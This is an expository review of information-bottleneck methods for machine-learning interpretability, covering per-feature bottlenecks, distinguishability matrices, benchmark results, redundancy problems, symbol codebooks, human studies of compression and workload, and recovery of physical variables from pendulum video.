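Concept bottleneck models need labelled concepts, but many datasets already have named input features. A table of bicycle rentals, for example, has columns for the hour, the temperature and the day of the week, and a user may want to know how much the model relies on each. Murphy and Bassett (2022) argue in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information* that a single VIB bottleneck over the whole input hides which features the retained information came from, because the code can be any function of all the features at once.

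Suppose two switches are each on or off at random, and a lamp is lit when exactly one of them is on. The best code under a single bottleneck keeps 1 bit, which records whether the switches differ. This code is sufficient and minimal, but it is just a copy of the answer. *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (Murphy and Bassett, 2023) uses the same relationship, called XOR, to show that a single bottleneck can extract the output without revealing anything about the structure of the input.

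### One encoder and one penalty per feature

The distributed information bottleneck gives each feature Xᵢ its own encoder, which receives only that feature and produces a code Zᵢ. A prediction network then combines all the codes. Training minimises

E[−log q(y|z₁,…,z_N)] + β Σᵢ E[KL(p(zᵢ|xᵢ)‖r(zᵢ))].

Information theorists developed this objective for combining sources that separate encoders have compressed. Murphy and Bassett first applied it to interpretation in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (2022). In their experiments on tabular data, each encoder had two hidden layers of 128 units and an eight-dimensional code, and the prediction network had two layers of 256 units. The prediction network can combine the features in any way it learns to.

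In the lamp example, the encoder for one switch has no access to the other, so perfect prediction requires 1 bit about each switch. The two codes together use twice as many bits as the single code, but they show that the lamp depends on both switches.

One training run produces a whole series of models. Murphy and Bassett start with β at 0.00002, where the penalty is negligible, and raise it exponentially to 2, where the codes carry no information. This takes 50,000 or 100,000 steps, depending on the dataset. The encoders keep changing as β rises, whereas flexible VIB rescales one fixed code. Training took a couple of minutes on the bicycle data and about two hours on their largest dataset, using one ordinary graphics card. When the target is a number, they replace the cross-entropy with the squared error. The useful range of β then depends on the target's units and has to be found again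 for each problem.

At each point in the run, the KL divergence of each feature's code roughly measures how much the model uses that feature. Following these values from strong compression to weak shows which features are worth including first.

These numbers indicate how much information about each feature is worth keeping at a given β, not each feature's share of the prediction. Whether today is a working day is a yes-or-no fact and can supply at most 1 bit, while the hour can supply up to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. The working-day bit might still improve the forecast more than the last two bits about the hour. Measuring what the model would lose without a feature takes a separate test.

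The KL divergence can also overstate how much information a code carries, so in their later work Murphy and Bassett use it only for training. To measure the information after training, they compare how likely a code is under its own input with how likely it is under about a thousand other inputs. This gives lower and upper bounds on I(Xᵢ;Zᵢ) that were only about 0.01 bits apart. The bounds are this close because each code carries little information, mostly under 2 bits. They are rarely this close for a code of a whole image.

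### Which values the model can distinguish

Knowing that a model uses 1 bit about a feature leaves open which bit it is. Murphy and Bassett answer this by measuring how much the codes for different values of the feature overlap. Their measure is the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

BC(a,b) = ∫ √[p(z|a) p(z|b)] dz.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient between the code distributions of two feature values is 1 when the distributions are identical, so that the prediction network cannot distinguish the values, and 0 when the distributions do not overlap. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, it equals exp(−d²/(8σ²)). Means of 1 and −1 with σ = 0.5 give 0.14, and raising σ to 1 gives 0.61.

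If a feature has four equally likely values, a, b, c and d, a code that identifies the value exactly carries 2 bits. A code that records only whether the value is in the group {a, b} or {c, d} carries 1 bit. Another way to carry 1 bit is to use four signals that overlap: a produces signal 1 or 2 with equal probability, b produces 2 or 3, c produces 3 or 4, and d produces 4 or 1. The signal has 2 bits of entropy, but 1 of them is random and carries no information about the value. In the first code, no two values share a signal. In the second, a and b always produce the same signal, as do c and d. In the third, a shares one signal with b and another with d, and c does the same, but a and c share none, and neither do b and d.

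| Pair of values | Exact value, 2 bits | Two groups, 1 bit | Overlapping signals, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b and c | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c and d | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| d and a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a and c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b and d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both codes carry one bit, but only the overlapping code sometimes separates a from b. Murphy and Bassett warn that people naturally imagine one bit as a single yes-or-no question, which would be wrong for the overlapping code.

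Arranging these overlaps in a grid, with one row and one column per value, gives a distinguishability matrix. Unlike the coordinates of an ordinary VIB code, the overlaps stay the same when the code is rotated or remapped in any other one-to-one way. In a small test with two yes-or-no interventions, one encoder separated its values horizontally and the other vertically, a difference Murphy and Bassett attributed to chance. Nobody has to interpret those directions, because the matrix's rows and columns are already labeled with the feature's values.

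The bicycle data contain 12 features describing the date, time and weather, and the target is the number of bikes rented. With a total of 2 bits, most of the model's information was about the hour, and it separated commuting times, the middle of the night and everything else. It also partly distinguished hot from cold, but did not use the season or the working-day column. At 4 bits, it used the working-day column and separated the morning commute from the evening one. By 16 bits, it used nearly all the information in the hour and distinguished winter from the warmer seasons.

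The matrix for the day of the week shows a soft version of the grouped code, divided mainly between weekdays and weekends, with intermediate overlaps among some of the days. A strict division would carry 0.86 of the 2.8 bits needed to identify the day. The training setup did not specify which days were alike. The result is convincing, although a person could have guessed it.

### Does it cost accuracy?

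Murphy and Bassett claim that their method gains interpretability without sacrificing predictive accuracy. They compare it with additive models, which add up a separate effect for each feature, so a person can plot each effect. One of these models also includes effects for pairs of features. The other comparisons are LassoNet, a neural network that drops whole features as its penalty rises, and NODE, an unrestricted model built from decision trees. Lower errors are better. For the two hospital datasets, MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III, the scores are areas under the ROC curve, and higher is better. This area is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

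| Model | Bike rentals (error) | Wine quality (error) | MIMIC-II (score) | MIMIC-III (score) | Search ranking (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, NAM | 99.9 | 0.71 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 0.591 |
| Additive, NODE-GAM | 100.7 | 0.71 | 83.2% | 81.4% | 0.582 |
| Additive with pairs | 49.8 | 0.67 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 0.562 |
| LassoNet | 46.0 | 0.68 | 83.4% | 79.4% | 0.567 |
| NODE | 36.2 | 0.64 | 84.3% | 82.8% | 0.557 |
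| Per-feature bottlenecks | 38.0 | 0.62 | 84.9% | 80.2% | 0.579 |

The bottleneck model did best on the wine dataset. It also had the best result on MIMIC-II, but the differences there are within the reported uncertainty of about 1 point. On bicycles it did far better than the simple additive models and came close to NODE. It scored below all three additive models on MIMIC-III, and on search ranking it did worse than LassoNet, NODE and the additive model with pairs. Murphy and Bassett describe its performance on several datasets as middling.

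The losses may have little to do with the bottlenecks. LassoNet, which had hidden layers of the same size, did even worse on MIMIC-III, so this kind of network may suit that dataset poorly. Training the bottleneck network without the KL penalty would have settled the question, but the comparison doesn't include that model.

A more serious problem is that the accurate models in the series are not the readable ones. With 4 bits, the bicycle model did about as well as the additive NAM, whose error was 99.9. The error of 38.0 presumably comes from a much less compressed model. As compression weakens, most of the matrices approach the one for the 2-bit code above, in which every value is distinct from all the others. They then show only that the model can use everything. Murphy and Bassett intend people to start with a coarse model and add detail gradually, which seems sensible, but an explanation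 of the 4-bit model leaves out whatever else the more accurate model has learned.

The advantage over LassoNet is clearer. LassoNet must include or exclude a whole feature, while a per-feature bottleneck can use only the most useful part of each one. On the bicycle data, for example, it can use part of the hour and part of the temperature. The bottleneck model reached most of its final performance there with a few bits, whereas LassoNet improved only after it had added several whole features. The benefit depends on the data, however. To classify mice from the levels of 77 proteins, the model needed information from many features at once, so even the compressed versions were complicated.

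### Circuits and glass

Murphy and Bassett checked the allocations against a known answer using a circuit of logic gates with ten binary inputs. They calculated how much information each of the 1,024 possible subsets of inputs carries about the output. A single sweep of β stayed close to the best achievable trade-off and found most of the best subsets. Input 3, which passes through the fewest gates, was selected first, followed by inputs 3 and 10 together. Pairs of inputs with identical roles received nearly identical allocations.

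For six smaller circuits, they also compared the method with Shapley values, a common importance measure that averages what an input contributes when added to every possible combination of the others. Both methods ranked the inputs in the same order in every circuit. The sweep also shows how the inputs work together. In a circuit made only of XOR gates, the three inputs have equal Shapley values, but the sweep shows that the output stays almost unpredictable until the model has substantial information about all three.

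A larger test used simulated glass under strain. The model had to predict whether the particles around a point were about to rearrange suddenly, given 100 measurements of particle density at different distances from that point.

| Glass | Accuracy with 1 bit | Accuracy with 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled gradually | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| Cooled rapidly | 69.5% | 85.4% |

With more than 20 bits, the model was about as accurate as an existing linear method that used all 100 measurements in full. For the gradually cooled glass, the single most useful bit came mainly from two densities near the centre, and the matrices showed a simple threshold on each. For the rapidly cooled glass, when the model used 20 bits in total, the code for one density carried more than 1 bit and effectively counted the particles in a nearby shell. A physicist can check findings like these, which Shapley values would not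 have provided because they give one number per measurement.

The explanation still depends on what one chooses to measure. When Murphy and Bassett used the positions of individual particles instead of densities, they had to share one encoder among all particles of the same type and use a different prediction network. The most informative particles again lay at particular distances from the centre, and their direction hardly mattered. This agreement is reassuring, but it is not guaranteed in general. If the bicycle table's columns were replaced with unnamed mixtures of them, the bottlenecks would allocate bits to the mixtures.

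### Redundant features

Features that overlap make the allocation ambiguous. Murphy, Zhang and Bassett (2024), in *Surveying the space of descriptions of a composite system with machine learning*, give an identity that helps to explain why:

Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Zᵢ) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖Πᵢ p(zᵢ)),

where Z is all the codes together. The last term is the total correlation between the codes of different features. The distributed objective therefore charges for the information in the codes and then charges again for any overlap between them.

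Suppose a table contains readings from two thermometers that always agree. Keeping the same bit from both counts as 2 bits in the objective but gives the prediction network only 1 bit of information. The model that keeps the fewest bits for the same prediction therefore uses only one thermometer, and the objective does not determine which. A person who sees zero bits next to the unused thermometer could easily mistake it for an uninformative one.

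Murphy, Yin and Bassett (2024), in *Which bits went where?*, analyzed a simulated network in which one unit stored the previous state of another, so the same information was available from either unit, one time step apart. Half of the training runs assigned the bit to the original unit and half to the copy. When they removed the original from the analysis, the ambiguity disappeared.

The same study applied the method to recordings of brain activity and behaviour in six mice. It measured transfer entropy, the information that one signal's past adds about another signal's future beyond what the second signal's own past provides. On its own, pupil size had the second-largest transfer entropy with a brain region that processes touch from the nose. Combined with facial movement and running, it contributed the least of the three. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the pupil data are redundant,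 which does not mean they are irrelevant.

*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* sets out the best possible trade-offs for distributed encoders, assuming that the inputs are independent of one another once the target is known. Two identical thermometers violate this assumption badly, as do the bicycle table's temperature and apparent temperature, so the theory offers limited help here. The loss can still be minimised for such inputs, but one should repeat the training with different seeds, and retrain without the chosen feature, before treating any allocation as a ranking of importance.

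Additive models also have trouble with overlapping features, so a plotted effect, though easier to read than a matrix, isn't necessarily more trustworthy. On the bicycle data, the NAM gave temperature and apparent temperature contradictory effects. Murphy and Bassett presume the cause was interactions that the NAM could not represent. The overlap itself could also be responsible, since an additive model can raise one effect and lower the other with little change in its predictions.

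### What stays hidden

Features that matter only in combination cause a different problem. If the codes for each light switch are wrong 11% of the time, they carry half a bit about each switch but together give only 0.29 bits about the lamp. With 1 bit about each switch, the model has the full bit about the lamp. The trade-off curve therefore bends inwards. With exact information terms, perfect codes are best below β = 0.5 and empty codes are best above it, so the half-bit codes are not optimal at any fixed β. Murphy and Bassett's sweep did pass smoothly through the intermediate codes, perhaps because the KL penalty is a loose bound or because the networks were still adjusting as β rose. These intermediate points are real models, but each may not be the best for the β at which it appeared.

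A single sweep is not always enough, either. In their 2024 survey of composite systems, Murphy and colleagues compressed each part of a system separately to find which information is redundant across parts and which is informative only in combination. One run covered every level of information for a system of five interacting magnetic spins, but four-by-four sudoku boards and four-letter sequences from English words needed a separate run at each level. The most redundant sudoku descriptions were easy to understand because they kept the same partial information about every square. The descriptions that relied most on combinations formed intricate patterns that Murphy and colleagues call less comprehensible.

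Even a perfect allocation does not explain the prediction network. The matrices show that the bicycle model distinguishes the morning from the evening commute, but not which has more rentals or whether rain changes the answer. The allocation for the lamp is the same whether the lamp lights when the switches differ or when they match. Murphy and Bassett acknowledge that their method can't support statements such as "changing this input from A to B changes the output from C to D". They suggest using it to find a small set of features and then fitting a model whose effects are easy to read. That would answer the remaining questions only for the new model, which may not work the same way as the original.

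*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes work that used separate bottlenecks to measure how much each state variable contributes to forecasting the chaotic motion of a double pendulum.

### Bottlenecks that mask the input

Other researchers use bottlenecks to explain individual predictions of a trained model. *Explaining a black-box using Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (2019) introduced VIBI, which selects a few features of each input that contain as little information as possible about the input while remaining informative about the model's decision.

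For images, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add noise inside the trained network. At each location in an intermediate layer, they replace the feature f with

z = λf + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the features. At λ = 1 the feature passes through unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. They then look for the values of λ that preserve the prediction while letting through as little information as possible, which gives a map of the image in bits. Regions that score close to zero are guaranteed to be unnecessary for the decision. On two image networks and three measures of quality, the method beat all ten alternatives in five of six settings.

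These maps can show why a model classified a particular photograph as a dog, whereas a distributed bottleneck describes what information a model uses across a whole dataset. Masking also suits images better, because the pixel at a given position can show something different in each photograph.

However, a mask can carry information. Suppose a selector receives the whole image and always reveals a pixel in the left corner for a 3 and one in the right corner for an 8. A prediction network trained alongside it can identify the digit from the position of the revealed pixel, even if both pixels are blank. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that methods that train a selector and a predictor jointly can encode predictions in their explanations in this way. Murphy and Bassett's encoders for tables can't, because the encoder for the hour, for example, doesn't receive the other columns. Their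 mouse study is less protected because each encoder also received the past of the brain signal, so a burst of information might come from the behaviour, the brain signal or an interaction between them.

Masking inside a network raises another problem, because the features at one location may already contain information from its neighbours. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *InfoCons* when explaining models that classify objects from points in three-dimensional space. In networks that combine neighbouring points, a simple mask rated nearly every point as important. They replaced the masked features with noise matched to the object's average features, to remove what was specific to one point while keeping a rough impression of its surroundings. The resulting subsets of points looked more like recognisable parts, such as the flower and the pot in a potted plant.

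Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, changes how the classifier is trained instead of how its predictions are explained. The training loss encourages the prediction to depend on a compact region of the image and discourages sensitivity elsewhere. Two weights balance these aims against classification, as β balances compression against prediction. But neither weight applies to a quantity measured in bits, because Shu uses "information bottleneck" as a name for the design and does not estimate the usual information terms. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in all 20 comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points, though some comparisons had no repeated runs. Existing explanation methods also located the labelled objects better on average. Results varied in a test that removes the pixels an explanation marks as important and checks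 whether the prediction gets worse, and on photographs of pets one network did worse with every explanation method. Training took about 2.4 times as long and used twice the memory.

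## Do people understand or use compressed representations better?

The researchers who made the per-feature matrices and information maps could interpret them. Testing whether compression helps anyone else requires varying the amount of compression and measuring how well people use the resulting representations. Only a few studies come close to doing this.

The slider experiment by Ross and colleagues also included an ordinary VAE. A VAE adds noise and a KL penalty to a plain autoencoder, so comparing the two roughly tests the effect of adding a bottleneck. All the models had five coordinates, and participants rated the difficulty of each from 1 to 7.

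| Measure | Autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes: problems finished | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Shapes: difficulty | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Curves: problems finished | 34% | 63% | 83% |
| Curves: difficulty | 5.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

People finished many more problems with the VAE than with the autoencoder, although Ross and colleagues describe the VAE's differences from the other models as only marginally significant. They ran 435 statistical tests, so they set a strict significance threshold. With shapes, people still found the VAE almost as hard as the autoencoder. A volunteer who thought aloud found that two of its sliders moved the shape diagonally, as expected if the model had learned a rotated pair of position coordinates. The experiment included only one positive bottleneck weight, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse with more compression.

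### Snapping a code to symbols

Sliders suit a code with a few continuous coordinates. If the code is a set of discrete symbols, people can look through a list of them instead. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) introduced the vector-quantised VIB (VQ-VIB) for this kind of code in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*. They wanted to train artificial agents to communicate more like humans.

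The encoder produces a noisy code z, as in an ordinary VIB. The program then replaces z with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of K learned vectors. The decoder receives only this entry, which serves as the symbol S.

Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, because a small change in z usually leaves the choice unchanged. The program therefore ignores the snapping step when it computes gradients, and passes them from the symbol straight back to z. Two further loss terms pull each code and its chosen entry towards each other. The full loss is

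task loss + λ‖x − x̂‖² + βR + codebook terms,

where x̂ is a reconstruction of the input and R is the usual VIB rate. The reconstruction term rewards symbols that describe the input in general, beyond what the current task requires.

VQ-VIB charges for complexity before the snapping, but the charge still limits what the symbol can carry:

I(X;S) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R.

The first step follows from the data processing inequality, because the program computes the symbol from z alone. In the earlier example, the encoder placed 3s at 1 and 8s at −1 with σ = 0.5, at a rate of 1.18 bits. If the codebook has entries at 1 and −1, the program picks the wrong one about 2.3% of the time, so the symbol carries 0.84 bits about the digit. A codebook with K entries also limits the symbol to log₂ K bits, which is just under 10 bits for 1,000 entries.

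Symbols avoid some of the problems with coordinates. A person can decode every codebook entry into a picture, see how often the encoder uses it, and check which inputs share it. Rotating the code and codebook together changes none of this, but it can make individual coordinates unreadable. However, a single symbol can't keep slant and thickness separate. Ten slants and ten thicknesses would need 100 symbols, one for each combination, much as the four-image code gave each image its own coordinate. Using two symbols per input would shorten the list, but a person would then have to work out what each one stands for.

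In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a colour game. One network, the encoder, receives a target colour from a set of 330 and sends a symbol, which another network uses to pick the target from two colours. As β rose, the encoder used fewer symbols, although the codebook stayed the same size. Distances between symbols closely followed perceived distances between colours, with an r² of 0.97, compared with 0.76 for symbols without learned positions.

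The networks' colour categories also resembled human ones. Tucker and colleagues compared them with colour names in 110 languages and measured how different each language was from its closest match among the networks. The average dissimilarity was 0.16 when they varied β and 0.42 when they trained only for success in the game. It was also 0.16 for symbols without learned positions, so the resemblance probably came from the trade-off and not from the snapping. They did not test whether a person could understand the symbols, and left experiments with people for later.

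### Choosing an encoder from pictures

Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*. They trained a series of encoders, from detailed to crude, and let a person choose one for a new task. This would be most useful when the person has too few labelled examples to select an encoder automatically.

Peng and colleagues changed how the encoder picks a codebook entry. The encoder outputs a point h, and the program chooses each entry ζ with probability proportional to exp(−‖h − ζ‖²). The loss penalises the entropy of this choice instead of the rate. They first trained the model to classify fine categories, such as ten types of clothing. They then raised the penalty step by step until the code was uninformative, saving encoders along the way. The whole run took about five minutes for the clothing images.

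In the published formula, the new penalty is the average uncertainty about which symbol an image will receive, which is not a bound on I(X;Z). An encoder that gave every image its own symbol with certainty would incur no penalty. In practice, though, raising the penalty reduced the number of symbols in use, and related images came to share a symbol. One clothing encoder used a single symbol for T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses.

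When Peng and colleagues raised the usual KL penalty in the original VQ-VIB, the encoder's choice among symbols became more random, but the number of symbols did not fall in this way. The pictures decoded from them became blurry mixtures of many kinds of clothing. Both methods eventually removed all the information, but only the entropy penalty produced a small set of clear pictures before that point.

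Peng and colleagues tested the encoders on new tasks by freezing them and training a small classifier on each. One task was to sort clothing into tops, shoes and other items. With one labelled image per group, the best entropy-penalised encoder reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 55% for the original VQ-VIB and 40% for a β-VAE. Accuracy rose with moderate compression but fell once the encoder could no longer separate the groups. Accuracy also peaked at about 70% on a second task, distinguishing living from non-living things in CIFAR-100 photographs, while the β-VAE stayed close to chance.

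The benefit depended on the task and the number of labels. When the new task was to sort the CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 groups, more compression only lowered accuracy. Peng and colleagues suggest that some of these groups, such as the two separate categories of vehicles, are too arbitrary for an encoder to find. With 50 labels per group, the most detailed encoders did nearly as well as any on the simpler tasks. The continuous β-VAE did best at identifying 1,010 species when there were many labels.

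Choosing an encoder automatically was harder with few labels. With two labels per clothing group, one for training and one for validation, the encoder that scored best on validation gave an average accuracy of 73%. The best encoder in the series exceeded 80% when both labels were used for training, but this requires knowing in advance which encoder is best.

For the human study, Peng and colleagues recruited 80 people online, 20 in each of four groups. For one of the two VQ-VIB versions, each participant saw either decoded pictures of the symbols or a plot of reconstruction error during training. Participants then chose one of four encoders for each of three ways of sorting the clothes. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

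| What participants saw | Tops, shoes, other | Ten separate types | Three arbitrary groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error plot, entropy penalty | 10% | 70% | 85% |
| Pictures, entropy penalty | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Error plot, KL penalty | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| Pictures, KL penalty | 10% | 90% | 90% |

Only the natural grouping into tops, shoes and other items called for a compressed encoder. The most detailed encoder was correct for the other two questions, so a person who always chose it would have answered both correctly. The main result is therefore that 11 of 20 people chose correctly from the clear pictures, compared with 2 of 20 from the error plot. The difference is significant (p < 0.01), but with only 20 people, the true success rate with the clear pictures could plausibly be between about a third and three quarters.

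The blurry pictures from the KL-penalised version were no more helpful than an error plot. This is some of the most direct evidence that the form of compression matters to people, because participants had the same task and the same kind of display. It also suggests that not every discrete bottleneck will be readable.

The instructions made the task easier than choosing an encoder in real use. Peng and colleagues told participants to prefer the fewest representations that could still distinguish the required groups, and gave two worked examples. People with pictures could apply this rule directly, while people with an error plot had no representations to count. The results show that people can follow the rule using pictures, but not that they would prefer a compressed encoder without being told to. Participants did more than count, though, since 90% saw that the three arbitrary groups, which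 put T-shirts with trousers and sandals, still required a detailed encoder.

Peng and colleagues scored each choice as right or wrong, so the 55% does not measure how much accuracy people's choices would have added on average. Some wrong choices might have added almost as much accuracy as the right ones.

People who pick a suitable encoder may also be unable to tell when its predictions are wrong. *HIVE* (Kim and Meister, 2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers, including two based on prototypes, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations increased participants' trust even in incorrect predictions, and participants could not use them to tell which predictions were correct.

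### Understanding and workload

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) varied complexity more systematically in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Their explanations described reward functions, which assign a value to each situation an artificial agent may encounter and so determine what it tries to do.

In one experiment, the reward function gave each square of a five-by-five grid a value between −1 and 1. Each explanation was a heat map that merged the squares into regions. Sanneman and colleagues chose the regions with an exact bottleneck method, where X was the square, Z the region and Y the reward. The grid was small enough that they didn't need a neural network or variational bound. Each square belongs to exactly one region, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the regions. For example, four regions of equal size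 would carry 2 bits.

They chose five levels of complexity, from one region to eight. Compressing the true reward more heavily also makes the explanation less accurate, so the effects of complexity and accuracy would be hard to separate. They therefore made other maps by compressing the wrong target, such as the square's horizontal position. These maps divided the grid into vertical strips that could be just as complex as the useful regions but predicted the reward much less accurately. They measured this inaccuracy as distortion, the mean squared error of the best prediction of the reward from the region.

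Participants answered two kinds of questions about the reward. They ranked a set of features by importance, and Sanneman and colleagues compared their pairwise judgements with the true ones. If the true order is A, B, C and a person answers A, C, B, two judgements match out of four distinct ones in the combined lists, for a score of 0.5. Participants also drew the path they thought would earn the most. Its score was

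1 − (best reward − participant's reward) / (best reward − worst reward).

If the best path earns 4, the worst earns −4 and the participant's path earns 2, the score is 0.75. Finally, participants rated their mental workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index.

The grid experiment had 51 participants and the colour experiment had 47, with 45 remaining in each after exclusions. Everyone saw one reward that varied smoothly and one that was patchy. The table gives rank correlations, and an asterisk marks those with p < 0.001.

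| Reward | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97* | −0.63* | 0.23 |
| Grid, patchy | −0.83* | −0.68* | 0.53* |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47* | not significant | 0.24 |
| Colours, patchy | −0.40* | not significant | 0.18 |

Understanding fell as distortion rose, most consistently in the ranking task. Workload rose with complexity, but only one of the four correlations was significant on its own. The other p-values are 0.13 for the smooth grid and 0.06 and 0.11 for the colours. With 45 people, a correlation of 0.24 would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, so the colour results may come from one-sided tests and be weaker evidence than they appear.

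When the analysis combined the smooth and patchy rewards and allowed for differences between people, reported workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments. Each unit of complexity added 33.5 points to a baseline of 79.8 in the grid experiment, and 39.4 points to a baseline of 156.2 in the colour experiment. If the units are bits, going from one region to eight equal ones would add about 100 points on the grid, more than doubling the reported workload.

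The path scores for colours showed no clear relation to distortion even in the combined data (p = 0.12). Sanneman and colleagues note that some people found the best path by guessing. The heat map for colours was also separate from the grid where people drew their paths, so they had to translate between the two. On the five-by-five grid, the map and the task used the same squares. The way a code is displayed may therefore matter as much as the number of bits it contains.

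These results do not show that compression improves understanding. Among the maps made for the true reward, more complex maps had less distortion, which was associated with better understanding and more effort. The results more strongly support choosing a relevant target, because at the same complexity, regions based on the reward lost less of the needed information than strips based on position. The −0.97 is perhaps less surprising than it looks, since nobody can rank squares correctly from a map that omits the differences between them.

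### Does one level suit every task?

Neither study found a single best level of compression. In Peng and colleagues' study, an intermediate encoder was best for three natural clothing groups when there were few labels, but the most detailed encoder was best for three arbitrary groups. The useful number of bits therefore depends on which distinctions the task needs as well as how many categories it has. In the reward study, the best level depends on how much effort one is willing to ask of people. Sanneman and colleagues propose setting a maximum workload, finding the corresponding complexity, and then minimising distortion. Their study had no time limit, so we don't know when extra workload would start causing mistakes.

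*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2024 survey of human studies, describes a method called COGAM that adjusts an explanation's complexity to the user's cognitive load. A series of bottlenecked encoders might allow something similar, but this would need a better measure of what each person finds difficult than the number of bits.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained 500 decision trees per dataset. Each tree reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input. Among the trees that met an accuracy threshold, they searched for the one whose answers people could work out fastest by hand. After each round of human timings, they used a statistical model to choose the next tree to test. The search did not use the usual measures of simplicity,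 so they could check afterwards which of those measures had been favoured by selecting for speed.

Lage and colleagues' search settled on a tree with the fewest decision points and the shortest paths for a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, but on one with the fewest features for census records. In simulations, the best tree by one measure could rank far down by another. They found that measuring the right property on a few examples could be better than measuring the wrong one precisely. This is a good reason to run even a small human test before penalizing bits, active coordinates or symbols and calling the result interpretable.

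The evidence about people's preferences is weak, though. The mushroom experiment had nine participants and the census one had seven, all machine learning students or postdocs, and the differences between trees were not statistically significant. Lage and colleagues had hoped to recruit online workers, but a pilot was too noisy. For two trees with different path lengths, the average answer times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of 2 to 3 seconds.

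It is hard to know how well these results would carry over to experts using a model for their own work. Most people can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a shoe. A biologist inspecting a code for tumours may need much finer distinctions, which a picture of a typical case might not show. Lage and colleagues cite an example in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Experts may also tolerate more complexity because they use the same model repeatedly.

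The small domain also let Sanneman and colleagues compute exact bottlenecks and score every answer, because the grid had only 25 squares and a known reward. They acknowledge that their method would be slow on larger problems and that explanations would be less accurate without the true reward. Simple images likewise helped Peng and colleagues, who could decode clothing symbols into recognisable pictures but found this harder for CIFAR-100. Researchers often show the closest training image instead, but a single photograph of a bird in a tree won't make clear that a symbol stands for both birds and the trees they sit in.

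### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

No human study from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary the weight of an information bottleneck and measure what people understand. Recent studies of explanations address the question only indirectly, and their findings differ on how much the amount of detail matters.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that the most complex and detailed explanations increased mental demand in a breast cancer task, while concise, visually clear ones showed the most promise for reducing it. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of an optimisation task with 213 participants, explanations reduced mental demand overall, and it fell from 64.1 to 59.4 with rule-based explanations. The three explanation formats did not differ significantly in total workload (p = 0.89). Adding information can therefore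 make a task easier if people would otherwise have to work out that information themselves.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) calculated an "explanation information load" for six ways of supporting a decision. Neither asking users for feedback (load 1.20) nor posing questions to them (load 1.97) significantly improved their accuracy. This result is another reason to doubt that one number can predict how useful an explanation will be, although the load score is not mutual information.

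Human tests of learned features can also be very small. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used four human raters and two AI models to judge pictures of 100 features from a sparse autoencoder. The raters described what each set of four pictures had in common and scored its clarity from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced it. The study compared ways of drawing the same features. To test compression, a study would need to keep the drawing method fixed, vary β, and have people use the features in a task with right answers.

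## Does the method recover the right variables when they are known?

Some tasks in physics and chemistry also have known variables to recover. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its angle and angular velocity, so researchers can train a bottleneck on video of a pendulum without supplying either variable, then check whether the code contains them. Per-feature bottlenecks start from named inputs, but a video has only pixels, so the code itself has to provide the variables.

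The usual check is a probe, a small model trained to predict a known variable from the frozen code. An accurate probe shows that the code holds the variable in an accessible form, but not that any single coordinate equals the variable, which the rotation argument gives little reason to expect.

### A pendulum on video

Martini and colleagues used 1,200 simulated one-second videos of a swinging rod, each with 60 frames of 28 by 28 pixels. The input X is a pair of consecutive frames, and the target Y is the pair that starts one frame later. A single encoder compresses both pairs, and training maximises

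I(Z_X;Z_Y) − β [I(X;Z_X) + I(Y;Z_Y)].

The prediction term compares two codes, so the network does not have to reconstruct frames. The symmetric objective comes from *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023), and Martini and colleagues added two assumptions about physical motion. The same encoder processes the past and the future, so their codes share the same coordinates, and a predictor estimates the future code by adding a small learned change to the past code. They estimated the prediction term with InfoNCE, matching each past code to its true future code within a batch of 1,024.

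To find the number of coordinates, they trained models of different sizes and compared the estimates of I(Z_X;Z_Y). The estimate rose when they went from one coordinate to two and then levelled off, which matches the pendulum's two state variables. The same procedure led to a window of two frames, because one frame shows the angle but not the speed. With these batches, the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so in a richer system the curve could flatten because of the estimator.

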